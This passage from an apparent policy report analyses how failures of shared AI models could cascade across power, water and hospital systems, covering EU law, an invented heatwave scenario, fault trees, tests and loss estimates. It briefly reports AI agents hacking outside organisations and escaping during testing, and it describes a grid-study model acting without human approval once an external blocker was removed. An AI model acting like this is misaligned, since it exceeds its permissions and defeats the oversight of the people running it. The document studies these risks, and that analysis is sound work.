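None of these incidents disrupted a critical service, but a model's part in a cascade would be reported to the regulator through the same system. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, even after a company files a report. That would be a serious weakness after a cascade, because the provider, the operators and their suppliers would each have reasons to blame someone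 else.

### Rules for models and duties for operators

Critics such as Hacker and colleagues object that rules about models miss risks that arise when models, software and people interact. A provider can test a model thoroughly without learning that every hospital in a region uses it on the same kind of ward. The Code partly addresses this criticism. It applies only to model providers, but under it they should consider the other software that may contain the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

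The main reply is that other EU rules cover the rest. Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. So are systems that triage emergency patients or dispatch ambulances. Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents.

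Two further laws apply whether or not an operator uses AI. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must have backups and crisis plans, manage the security of their supply chains, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A severe disruption can count as significant even if it is fully reversible, so the day-long blackout would probably qualify if a fault in the operator's computer systems had caused it. However, the operator sends the warning to national cybersecurity authorities and need not mention a general-purpose model.

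The Critical Entities Resilience Directive comes closest to dealing with cascades directly. EU countries had to identify their most important operators by 17 July 2026. Most of these operators must then assess how far they and other sectors depend on each other. They have nine months after the government notifies them, so an operator notified in August 2026 has until May 2027. Banks and digital infrastructure companies are exempt from this duty because other laws cover them.

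These duties address the criticism well for outages, because only the operators themselves can take steps such as training hospital staff to work without a model or keeping a power grid's manual switches in working order. They address it less well for shared errors. Ten hospitals can each assess their risks carefully and all miss that they bought the same model under different product names. The model's provider is better placed to notice, but companies that resell the model may not tell the provider who their customers are.

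NIS2 is a partial solution because it lets EU countries and the Commission jointly assess the risks of a critical technology supply chain. They could use that power to find out which critical services depend on each leading model.

Operators also need to investigate for themselves when a supplier has a problem. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident* argues that a supplier's statement covers only what happened on the supplier's side, and that an organisation using an AI system must document how the incident affected its own operations. A regulator would need both accounts to reconstruct how a failure spread.

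### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission says it prefers to hold technical talks with companies before using these powers.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients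 after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

These cases raised the new legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes testing. If they are right, the rules might not cover an agent that started a cascade from a laboratory, even though they would cover the same agent once a customer was using it. The Code supports the opposite view because it directs signatories to manage risks throughout development.

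According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders calling for full enforcement, including fines and withdrawals where necessary. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims itself, since the strictest duties depend on what providers declare. The Commission is not known to have fined a provider or restricted a model so far.

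Accidental cascades have not been a visible priority for the European Commission. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives threats to fundamental rights and the Code's four fixed risks as examples of large-scale harm. The reported questions to companies are about attacks, escapes and oversight, not about hospitals or power grids that depend on one model.

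The July 2026 amendments postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

Providers also have until 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Operators replace critical software slowly, so some of the models they depend on most may be among the last to come under the rules.

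## Foreseeing a cascade with dependency maps, scenarios and tests

The Code requires companies to write scenarios for each systemic risk, but writing a realistic scenario about a power grid or a hospital requires knowing who relies on which model. An assessor looking for cascades therefore first maps those dependencies, then writes scenarios from the map and tests the weak points.

### The dependency map

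For each critical service, a useful map records:

- the product that staff use, and the model and version inside it
- the suppliers between the operator and the provider, including the cloud company and the data centre
- the decisions that rely on the model's answers
- the fallback, how much work it can handle and how long it lasts

The assessor then looks for models that several neighbouring services share, and for fallbacks that would run out before a repair.

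An incomplete map of dependencies worsened a cascade in Texas in February 2021. During a severe winter storm, power companies cut electricity to some areas to protect the grid. Many gas companies had not registered their facilities as critical customers, so the cuts hit some facilities that produced gas for power stations. Less gas then reached the power stations, which deepened the electricity shortage, although frozen equipment was a bigger cause.

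Maps of AI dependencies also go out of date quickly, because a software company can switch its product to another model overnight, whereas a water main stays in place for decades. Operators can use their contracts to require notice of such switches.

### Who holds each piece

| Information | Who usually has it | Who often lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model a product contains | The company that sells the product | The operator |
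| Which data centres run the model | The provider and its cloud company | The operator and the product's seller |
| Which decisions rely on the answers | The operator | The provider |
| Unofficial use of chatbots at work | Individual employees | Their managers |
| How long the fallback lasts | The operator | The provider and neighbouring services |
| Which operators a country considers critical | National authorities | The provider |

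No single party has all of this information, not even the provider, which may see the requests without knowing that they come from a hospital.

Thapa and colleagues describe two further gaps. Tools for listing all the parts of an AI system are still immature, and nobody records when staff use AI without approval, for instance to diagnose a fault. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) that the US AI sector lacks mapping and information sharing because the government hasn't formally recognised it as critical infrastructure.

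Cost is another obstacle. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies underinvest in preparing for failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. For example, a hospital that pays for a thorough dependency map also protects neighbours that don't contribute to it.

A complete map would also be useful to an attacker. A national authority could keep it confidential and tell each operator only what it needs to know, for example that two neighbouring services use the same model.

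### Starting lists of risks

A checklist makes an assessor less likely to overlook something. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known list made with the AI Act's definition in mind. The researchers searched three academic databases, found 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted what these described into 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. They recorded what the literature discussed without judging how plausible it was.

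None of the 13 categories is the disruption of critical sectors, even though recital 110 names it. The nearest are "economy", which includes financial instability, and "security", which includes cyber warfare. Cascades appear mainly among the sources:

- reliance on a few dominant models
- dependence on particular providers
- platforms that create central points of failure
- heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors
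- connections that let a fault in one part of a network affect the rest

Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, like climate change. That description fits discrimination or the loss of public trust much better than a blackout. The list also omits hurried software repairs, so an assessor who used nothing else could miss a case like the PHP emergency.

Other lists fill some of the gaps. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, pair sources of risk with ways to manage them, and warn that their catalogue is not exhaustive. The scheme by Hacker and colleagues includes shared models among its four levels. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, used scenarios instead of a literature search. In their smart electricity grid scenario, AI agents that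 trade power could all follow the same signals, or keep prices high without explicit agreement, even if no agent is faulty.

### An invented city in a heatwave

A scenario should describe a complete path from cause to harm. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), it needs a starting hazard, the conditions that make the hazard dangerous, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm.

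The following example, including its times and numbers, is invented. A city's power, water and hospital operators use maintenance assistants from three software companies. All three products contain the same general-purpose model.

| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | A model update makes the assistants treat high temperature readings in hot weather as sensor errors | Testing the update on alarms from past heatwaves |
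| Tuesday 10:00 | Alarms report overheating in a transformer and, during test runs, in the water station's generator and the hospital's spare cooling unit. The assistants advise waiting until Friday | Measuring the temperature by hand within 29 hours |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The transformer disconnects, and a second one takes the whole load. The assistant dismisses its temperature alarm too | Cutting power to less urgent customers within 20 minutes |
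| 15:20 | The second transformer disconnects. The water station switches to its generator | Restoring power, or repairing the generator before it fails |
| 16:00 | The generator overheats and pumping stops. The city's tank holds water for five hours | A mobile generator, or water rationing |
| 21:00 | The tank is empty, so the hospital's main cooling unit stops. The spare unit starts | A water tanker for the hospital |
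| 22:00 | The spare unit overheats. The hospital has to move 60 patients, but nearby hospitals have 20 free beds | Moving patients earlier, or portable coolers |

The wrong advice on Tuesday is a common-mode failure. The cascade starts on Wednesday, when the power loss stops the water supply, and that stops the hospital's cooling. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that correlated failures alone don't demonstrate a cascade. Here, the three faults would have remained separate maintenance problems if the hospital's main cooling unit hadn't needed water and the water station hadn't needed electricity.

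Intervening on Tuesday would be cheapest and leave the most time. An engineer with a handheld thermometer at any one of the three sites could have protected the hospital's patients, because the cascade depended on every one of the neglected machines. By Wednesday afternoon the choices are harder. Halving the city's water use from 16:00 would make the tank last until 02:00, so the hospital would keep its main cooling unit if crews could restore power by midnight. But someone would have to order rationing while the tank was still full.

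### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

Engineers have several methods for finding such paths systematically. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards, using AND where several things must go wrong together and OR where any one is enough. For the hospital to lose all its cooling, four things must go wrong:

- the transformer fails
- controllers don't cut the load in time
- the water station's generator fails
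- the hospital's spare cooling unit fails

Engineers call this a minimal cut set, meaning that the harm no longer follows if any item is removed. A single bad update to a model underlying all four items can cause every failure, even though four separate failures on the same day seem very unlikely. An analyst can include that common cause in the fault tree only if somebody already knows about it, so the dependency map comes first.

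An event tree starts from a chosen event, such as the loss of the transformer, and branches on whether each defence works. In the city, the branches could cover whether controllers cut the load, whether the water station's generator keeps running, whether emergency water arrives and whether the spare cooling unit works. Four yes-or-no branches could produce 16 paths, but any "yes" protects the hospital, so only five outcomes matter. The tree is good at showing the order of events and the time left at each step. However, it covers only the starting events the analyst thought of, and it doesn't explain why several defences might fail together.

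Nuclear engineers combine the two methods, using fault trees to study why each defence in an event tree might fail. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), this kind of modelling is still at an early stage for the most advanced AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) points out that AI systems can also create paths to failure that nobody has drawn. For example, an agent may finish a task in an unexpected way that no branch of the tree covers.

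System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. The analyst draws who controls what and which information they receive, then checks each instruction for four kinds of danger. The city has an example of each:

- Someone gives a harmful instruction, such as the advice to wait until Friday.
- Nobody gives a necessary one, such as the order to cut the load.
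- It comes at the wrong time, such as a call for a water tanker at 20:55.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long, such as rationing that ends before pumping restarts.

STPA suits AI well because it can find hazards even when everything works as designed. In the city, engineers follow their priority lists and each operator obeys its own rules, but the analyst would notice that the engineers' only information about the temperature comes from a sensor the assistant has told them to ignore.

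*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an AI system under control and identified causes of hazards that less structured methods might miss. Mylius also noted that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

The method takes a lot of work, and it doesn't show which hazards are most likely. If the hospital analyses only its own building, it will still miss the shared model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explores using language models to reduce this work, but an assessor who used the city's model to look for hazards might repeat its mistake about hot weather.

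### What tests have measured

Scenarios are arguments about what could happen, and tests can check some of their steps. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, meaning a computer model that uses measurements from the real grid. The language model could choose among approved analysis tools, but a separate program blocked any action with outside effects until a person approved it.

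In 590 runs covering 118 tasks, the model chose the right tool 96.5% of the time and completed the task 93.7% of the time. The separate program enforced its rules in every run. When the researchers removed it, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that required approval, so the protection had come from the program rather than the model.

Such a barrier would have done little on Tuesday in the invented city, because it stops an assistant from acting without permission, and the bad advice that day was to do nothing.

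Judging an agent only by its final answer can also hide weaknesses, because an agent that guessed correctly may guess wrongly on a harder case. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on studies of what happens to a power grid when parts of it fail. The agents differed in whether they found the most dangerous failure, how they used a limited number of checks, and whether evidence supported their reports.

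In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents ran a simulated nuclear control room under attack, and the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7–12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. About a third of sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. If four models each failed independently 10% of the time, at least one would fail in 34% of sessions (1 − 0.9⁴), so the failures overlapped about as little as they would by chance, unlike the shared errors models make on multiple-choice tests. This is encouraging for operators who use a mix of models, although the study tested deliberate attacks on a simplified plant, not mistakes models make without being attacked.

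Other experiments test the people who receive the advice. In a study described in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), people relied too heavily on AI recommendations, and increasingly so over time, even when the sessions were short and spread out. Earlier research summarised in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) links excessive reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. These findings make the engineers' mistake on Tuesday more plausible, since they would have had months of mostly good advice and a convincing explanation for the alarm.

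An assessor can test for this by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergencies, half of them with AI recommendations, some of which were deliberately wrong. A similar drill at the water company would show how many engineers check the AI's recommendation with a thermometer.

### Exercises across sectors

Exercises can test whether organisations work together under pressure. The largest for the North American grid is GridEx, which NERC runs every two years. Its results suggest that the links between sectors are a persistent weak point:

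- **2021:** Participants found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*.
- **2023:** Power companies coordinated less with water companies than the organisers expected, and had trouble coordinating with outside organisations in general, as WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, reported.
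- **2025:** Gas, water and telecommunications companies took part, and participation by small and medium-sized power companies rose by 70%, according to SecurityWeek.

The report on the 2025 exercise recommended that military sites and the power industry build a shared picture of how much those sites depend on the grid, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. This would in effect be a dependency map. The American Public Power Association says the report also sets out improvements for the next exercise, in 2027.

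GridEx concentrates on attacks. The 2025 scenario included drones, military threats and a sporting event, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). An exercise based on the invented city would need to begin with no attacker and an AI assistant whose answers sound confident. Otherwise participants would know from the start that something was wrong, and the exercise wouldn't test the hardest step, which is noticing the problem.

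A study closer to the subject comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, which has spent 100 days examining how AI-related cyber disruption could affect services that keep people alive. It will present its findings on 9 December 2026, according to its *100 Days Later* (2026).

### Why a model can pass and still take part

A high average score can hide a weakness that matters only on certain days. Suppose a test for the city's maintenance assistant has 1,000 questions, ten of them about temperature alarms in extreme heat. A model that gets only those ten wrong scores 99%. During a heatwave, such alarms might make up half of the real cases, so the model would be wrong half the time at every operator that uses it.

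Correct advice can also cause trouble. After the power cut, the assistants might sensibly tell the water company, the hospital and a telephone company to each hire a mobile generator. If the only local supplier has just one generator, two of the three will wait for equipment that never arrives. Each answer would pass a test on its own, so testers would find the problem only by adding up the orders.

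Researchers usually test systems with clear boundaries, but real failures can cross from one sector to another through shared AI. Thapa and colleagues call this difference a "scope gap". Researchers could run a better test by connecting simulations of the grid, the water network and the hospitals, giving all of them the same bad advice on the same day, and recording which buffer runs out first.

### How good the warnings have been

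The Texas cascade had clear warnings. After a cold spell caused power cuts there in February 2011, federal regulators recommended better winter protection for power stations and gas equipment. The advice was voluntary, and many companies didn't follow it. Ten years later, the much worse storm left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power. Developments Today's *Post-Uri reforms showed progress, not closure*, a summary of a Utility Dive story, reports that changes in the gas industry after 2021 helped protect the grid during a winter storm in January 2026.

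NERC's May 2026 alert about data centres was also accurate, but it came 11 weeks before the large loss of demand in Virginia, too late to prevent it.

The Carnegie Endowment has a weaker claim to foresight. In 2023 it was already studying how dependence on cloud services might go wrong (Carnegie Endowment (2023)), and Pendleton and colleagues say that several large outages have since demonstrated the risks described in their January 2024 paper. The general warning was right, but it was easy to make because large cloud outages had happened before. A more demanding test would be whether a warning identified the services that failed and how the failure reached them.

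Some cascades caught even specialists unprepared. The Iberian grid's automatic defences were designed for a different problem from the one that arose in the blackout. Few people would have guessed that a security program would cause the CrowdStrike outage, although many had worried about reliance on a small number of technology companies.

In these cases, people often knew about the dependency but not the trigger. This is a good reason to spend more on fallbacks and buffers than on predicting the exact first event. Fallbacks and buffers help whatever the cause, as a tank holding five hours of water does whether the pumps stopped because of bad AI advice or a fallen tree.

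A few well-known cases can't show how reliable warnings are, because people remember the warnings that came true. A fair record would list predictions before their outcomes were known, then count the cascades that nobody predicted and the predicted cascades that never happened. No such record is known for cascades involving AI.

### Near misses as data

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness sooner. Suppose an engineer in the invented city had checked an alarm during a warm week in May and found the machine really was overheating. The engineer would have repaired it and probably forgotten the assistant's mistake. But if customers of all three software companies had reported similar mistakes, and the companies had passed the reports on, the provider could have found the flaw before the heatwave.

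The power industry already publishes lessons from small events. In June 2026 NERC released two, one about a control system's switch to its backup and the other about a loss of telecommunications "due to Lack of Contractor Oversight" (NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026)). Less than five months later, trouble on a contractor's network led to the US ground stop. The telecommunications loss and the ground stop may have had little else in common, but the NERC lesson would have given an aviation official who read it a reason to ask how closely anyone was monitoring that network.

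A rise in near-miss reports can be hard to interpret because it may mean more danger or more honest reporting. People also stop reporting if they expect punishment. US aviation has addressed that fear since 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and others. A similar system for AI in critical services would need to record the model involved, its advice, who noticed the mistake and how much time was left to correct it.

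## Estimating how likely and how damaging a cascade would be

An event tree like the one for the invented city becomes an estimate once each branch has a probability. The following figures are invented too. A region's shared AI model develops two serious faults a year. Staff fail to catch one fault in ten before it disrupts a service. One in 20 of those disruptions reaches a second sector, and one in five of those lasts more than a day. The expected number of long disruptions across sectors is

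2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year

or one in 500 years.

If each of the three probabilities may be wrong by a factor of 3, the result could be up to 27 times too high or too low. The annual probability could then be anywhere from about 0.00007 (once in 13,500 years) to about 0.05 (once in 19 years). It reaches these extremes only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and lognormal, with a 90% chance that each estimate is within a factor of 3, the combined 90% range is narrower, from about 0.0003 to 0.013. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one branch may well be too optimistic about the others.

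It would take many years to learn from experience how likely a cascade is. If N years pass without one, statisticians can rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual rates above about 3/N. Confirming a rate below one cascade in 500 years would therefore take about 1,500 years of cascade-free records from one region, or 15 years from each of 100 regions. Regions that share an AI model don't provide independent evidence, so 15 years of records from 100 such regions would not be enough.

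### When one cause affects every branch

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. The 0.05, for instance, has to be the share of uncaught faults that reach a second sector. If an assessor estimates it from records of all faults, the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a shared cause can make the result far too low.

Suppose one fault in ten happens during a heatwave, when staff are overloaded, neighbouring services have no spare capacity and repair crews are busy elsewhere.

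| | Ordinary conditions | Heatwave | Average over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff miss the fault | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| It reaches a second sector | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| It lasts over a day | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| All three happen | 0.015% | 11.4% | 1.16% |

The first three averages are unchanged, and multiplying them gives 0.1%, but the true figure is 1.16%. With two faults a year, a long disruption across sectors happens about once in 43 years instead of once in 500, and nearly always during a heatwave. This is similar to the effect in the beta-factor formula, where a small shared cause outweighs all the independent failures.

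AI could be a shared cause of this kind. If staff use the faulty model to check alarms, plan repairs and order parts, one flaw affects all three branches. Dependence can also make plain multiplication overstate the danger, for example if a large fault spreads more easily but is also easier to notice.

### The inoperability input-output model

To estimate how far a loss spreads between sectors, engineers often use the inoperability input-output model. Inoperability, q, is the share of its normal service that a sector has lost. The basic equation is

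q = Aq + c

where c is the direct damage and A is a table of dependencies. In *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011), which applies the model to infrastructure protection, each entry in A is the influence of one sector's loss on another.

Suppose a fault directly removes 20% of telecoms service. Power depends on telecoms by 0.3, telecoms on power by 0.6, and hospitals on power by 0.4 and on telecoms by 0.3. Then

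telecoms = 0.20 + 0.6 × power

power = 0.3 × telecoms

hospitals = 0.4 × power + 0.3 × telecoms

Substituting the second equation into the first gives telecoms = 0.20 + 0.18 × telecoms, so telecoms loses 0.20/0.82, or about 24%. Power loses about 7% and hospitals about 10%. The telecoms loss grows from its initial 20% because part of it comes back through the power sector. The 0.18 measures the strength of that loop and works much like a propagation ratio.

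The model is easy to use because it leaves out a lot:

- **Thresholds.** Doubling the direct damage always doubles every loss. A real hospital may cope with 10% less power and have to evacuate at 30%.
- **Time.** The equation gives a final state without a clock, so it ignores how long buffers such as a hospital's diesel last.
- **Substitution.** Staff can switch to radios, and patients can go elsewhere. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) recommends general-equilibrium models for this, since they can represent substitution and nonlinear effects. They also need more data.

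The equation can even give impossible answers. If power and telecoms each depended on the other by 0.9, telecoms would lose 105% of its service. A good estimate would be most useful for such tightly linked sectors.

The dependencies between sectors are hard to measure. Economists usually calculate them from national input-output tables, and *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) applies the standard procedure to electricity. Each dependency is the share of one sector's output that another sector buys, so if hospitals buy 2% of a power company's electricity, the dependency is 0.02. That number measures how much business the power company loses if the hospitals close, not what happens to the hospitals if the power fails. The procedure therefore suits losses that travel upstream, from customers to suppliers, while a blackout mostly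 harms people downstream.

The special vocabulary adds little to this version of the inoperability model. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) describes Dietzenbacher and Miller's 2015 criticism that the model is the ordinary input-output model, which Wassily Leontief developed decades earlier, with each loss divided by the sector's normal output.

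Some dependencies involve no purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airline doesn't buy its employees' train journeys, so that link would be missing from its row in the table. An engineer's use of a free chatbot to interpret alarms would be missing for the same reason.

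### What large disruptions have cost

Past disruptions give some idea of the possible damage, although nobody has measured their full cost. A company can count its own cancelled sales and extra spending, as Delta did after the CrowdStrike outage, but estimates for a whole economy always involve a model.

The figures below for real events come from the insurance company Parametrix, the US–Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the Spanish employers' confederation CEOE. The scenarios come from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, working with the University of Cambridge and the modelling company AIR. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

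| Disruption | Estimated cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Modelled direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
| North American blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion | Range of estimates for the United States only |
| Texas freeze and power cuts, 2021 | $80–130 billion | Early estimates of direct and indirect losses |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | €1.6 billion | Early estimate for Spain, about 0.1% of yearly output |
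| Scenario: a leading cloud company offline in the US for 3–6 days (2018) | $6.9–14.7 billion | Modelled losses of US businesses |
| Scenario: cyberattack on the north-eastern US grid (2015) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Modelled damage and lost output, including later years |
| Scenario: cyberattack on a major payments system (2023) | $3.5 trillion | Modelled loss of world output over five years, averaged over three levels of severity |

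The Lloyd's grid scenario is far more expensive than the real blackouts, even per person. CEOE's figure comes to about €33 for each person in Spain, and the 2003 estimates to roughly $100–250 for each American who lost power. The scenario's lower figure is about $2,600 for each of the 93 million people affected. In the scenario, attackers physically damage 50 generators, some areas stay dark for weeks, and the estimated cost includes the slower growth that follows. Most of the gap therefore comes from assumptions about duration and recovery.

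A damage estimate can depend as much on what it includes as on the event itself. For the 2021 storm, the US weather agency NOAA put direct damage at about $24 billion across several states, while the Dallas Fed's range for Texas alone is more than three times as high because it includes indirect losses. Much of the damage in both figures, such as burst pipes, came from the cold itself and would have happened without a power cut.

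Insurance claims understate the total loss. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10–20% of the losses it estimated from the CrowdStrike outage, since many policies exclude short outages or cap the payment. Insurers also choose severe scenarios to test whether they could pay the resulting claims, and an insurance market has a commercial reason to publicise large uninsured losses. The scenarios help show how losses could build up, but they are poor evidence of how often such losses would occur.

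None of these estimates concerns general-purpose AI, but they can indicate the scale of damage if an AI fault caused a similar disruption, because a hospital without power suffers much the same losses whatever the cause. Repair time and the number of places affected at once could differ.

### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Multiplying a cascade's frequency by its cost gives the expected annual loss. A cascade with a frequency of 0.002 a year and a cost of $5 billion has an expected loss of $10 million a year. The actual loss would be zero in nearly every year and $5 billion in a very rare one.

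The problem gets worse when losses have a heavy tail. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as rare:

| Size of loss | How often | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Every year | $10 million |
| $100 million | Every 10 years | $10 million |
| $1 billion | Every 100 years | $10 million |
| $10 billion | Every 1,000 years | $10 million |

The true average is $40 million a year. About nine in ten decades include neither of the two largest losses, and a typical one of those gives an average of $20 million, half the true figure. A decade that includes the $10 billion loss gives an average of about $1 billion, 25 times the true figure. Adding a row for $100 billion would raise the true average, as would each further row, so in this pattern the average depends on the largest loss that anyone thinks possible.

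Real blackouts follow a somewhat milder pattern. In a 2009 paper, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman analysed 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Among the larger ones, a blackout affecting ten times as many customers was about 20 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about half as much to the average as the one before, and the total approaches a limit. They couldn't rule out other heavy-tailed curves, which give different estimates for blackouts larger than any in the data.

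An average also doesn't show whether losses happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up the same way whether or not they are related, as long as the individual losses stay the same. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. The expected total is $1 million a year either way. If the failures are independent, it is practically impossible for all ten hospitals to fail in the same year. But if they share one model and only its faults cause the losses, all ten fail together about once a century and lose $100 million in total.

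Insurers estimate the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. EU rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. A health ministry could similarly estimate the chance that more than a fifth of a region's emergency departments will close on the same day. That chance is harder to estimate than the average number of closures, but knowing it would show how many spare beds the region needs.

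### Surveys and forecasts

Where there are few records, researchers often ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming they would add practical, cost-effective ones.

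Without further safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards, the estimate was still at least 5% for every risk.

Damage to infrastructure was listed as one of ten ways in which any of the 24 risks could do harm, not as a risk itself. The closest risks were unreliable AI and "multi-agent risks", a category that includes cascading failures. An expert who gave multi-agent risks a high number may have been thinking of a financial crash, so the results contain no probability for an AI-caused blackout.

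The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies across the scale. It can mean more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or a continental infrastructure collapse, with "multiple countries without power" as the example. Read literally, that example fits the Iberian blackout, which cost a small fraction of $100 billion and caused far fewer than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they warn against combining the risks. Treating 18 risks of 10% each as independent would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but they didn't ask about that combined probability, and many of the catastrophes would overlap.

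About 45% of the panel members who named their type of employer worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and some had put themselves forward, which may have favoured people who were already worried. People who study a danger for a living also have some professional interest in it being seen as important, and AI companies have an interest in playing it down. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it didn't influence the results.

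Other groups give much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. Part of the gap exists because one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Part may also reflect who made the estimates, since subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

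Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a slightly different question from a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Selection can also push answers the other way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

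The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for a cascade, and its chapter on risks has no section on cascades. It covers the subject mainly as a difficulty for governments. Bengio and colleagues warn about reliance on a few shared models but describe the evidence of related failures among deployed AI agents as limited. They add that computer scientists can't yet give the kind of numerical reliability guarantees that older safety-critical industries often require, so the first branch of any event tree has no firm probability.

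That report appeared in February 2026, before most of the year's incidents. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated "critical system risks" as already more pronounced than some other risks, citing more high-risk uses and growing harm. Its incident data, which run to the end of August, come from an OECD database of media reports, so the counts also rise when journalists pay more attention.

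### Could a cascade threaten humanity?

The most severe outcome to assess is permanent harm to humanity as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in their October 2026 paper that even a very wide infrastructure failure would not establish that a cascade could cause such harm. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

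Their reasoning separates the catastrophe from what follows. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q the probability that humanity then avoids all three outcomes. The existential risk that comes with such a catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q)

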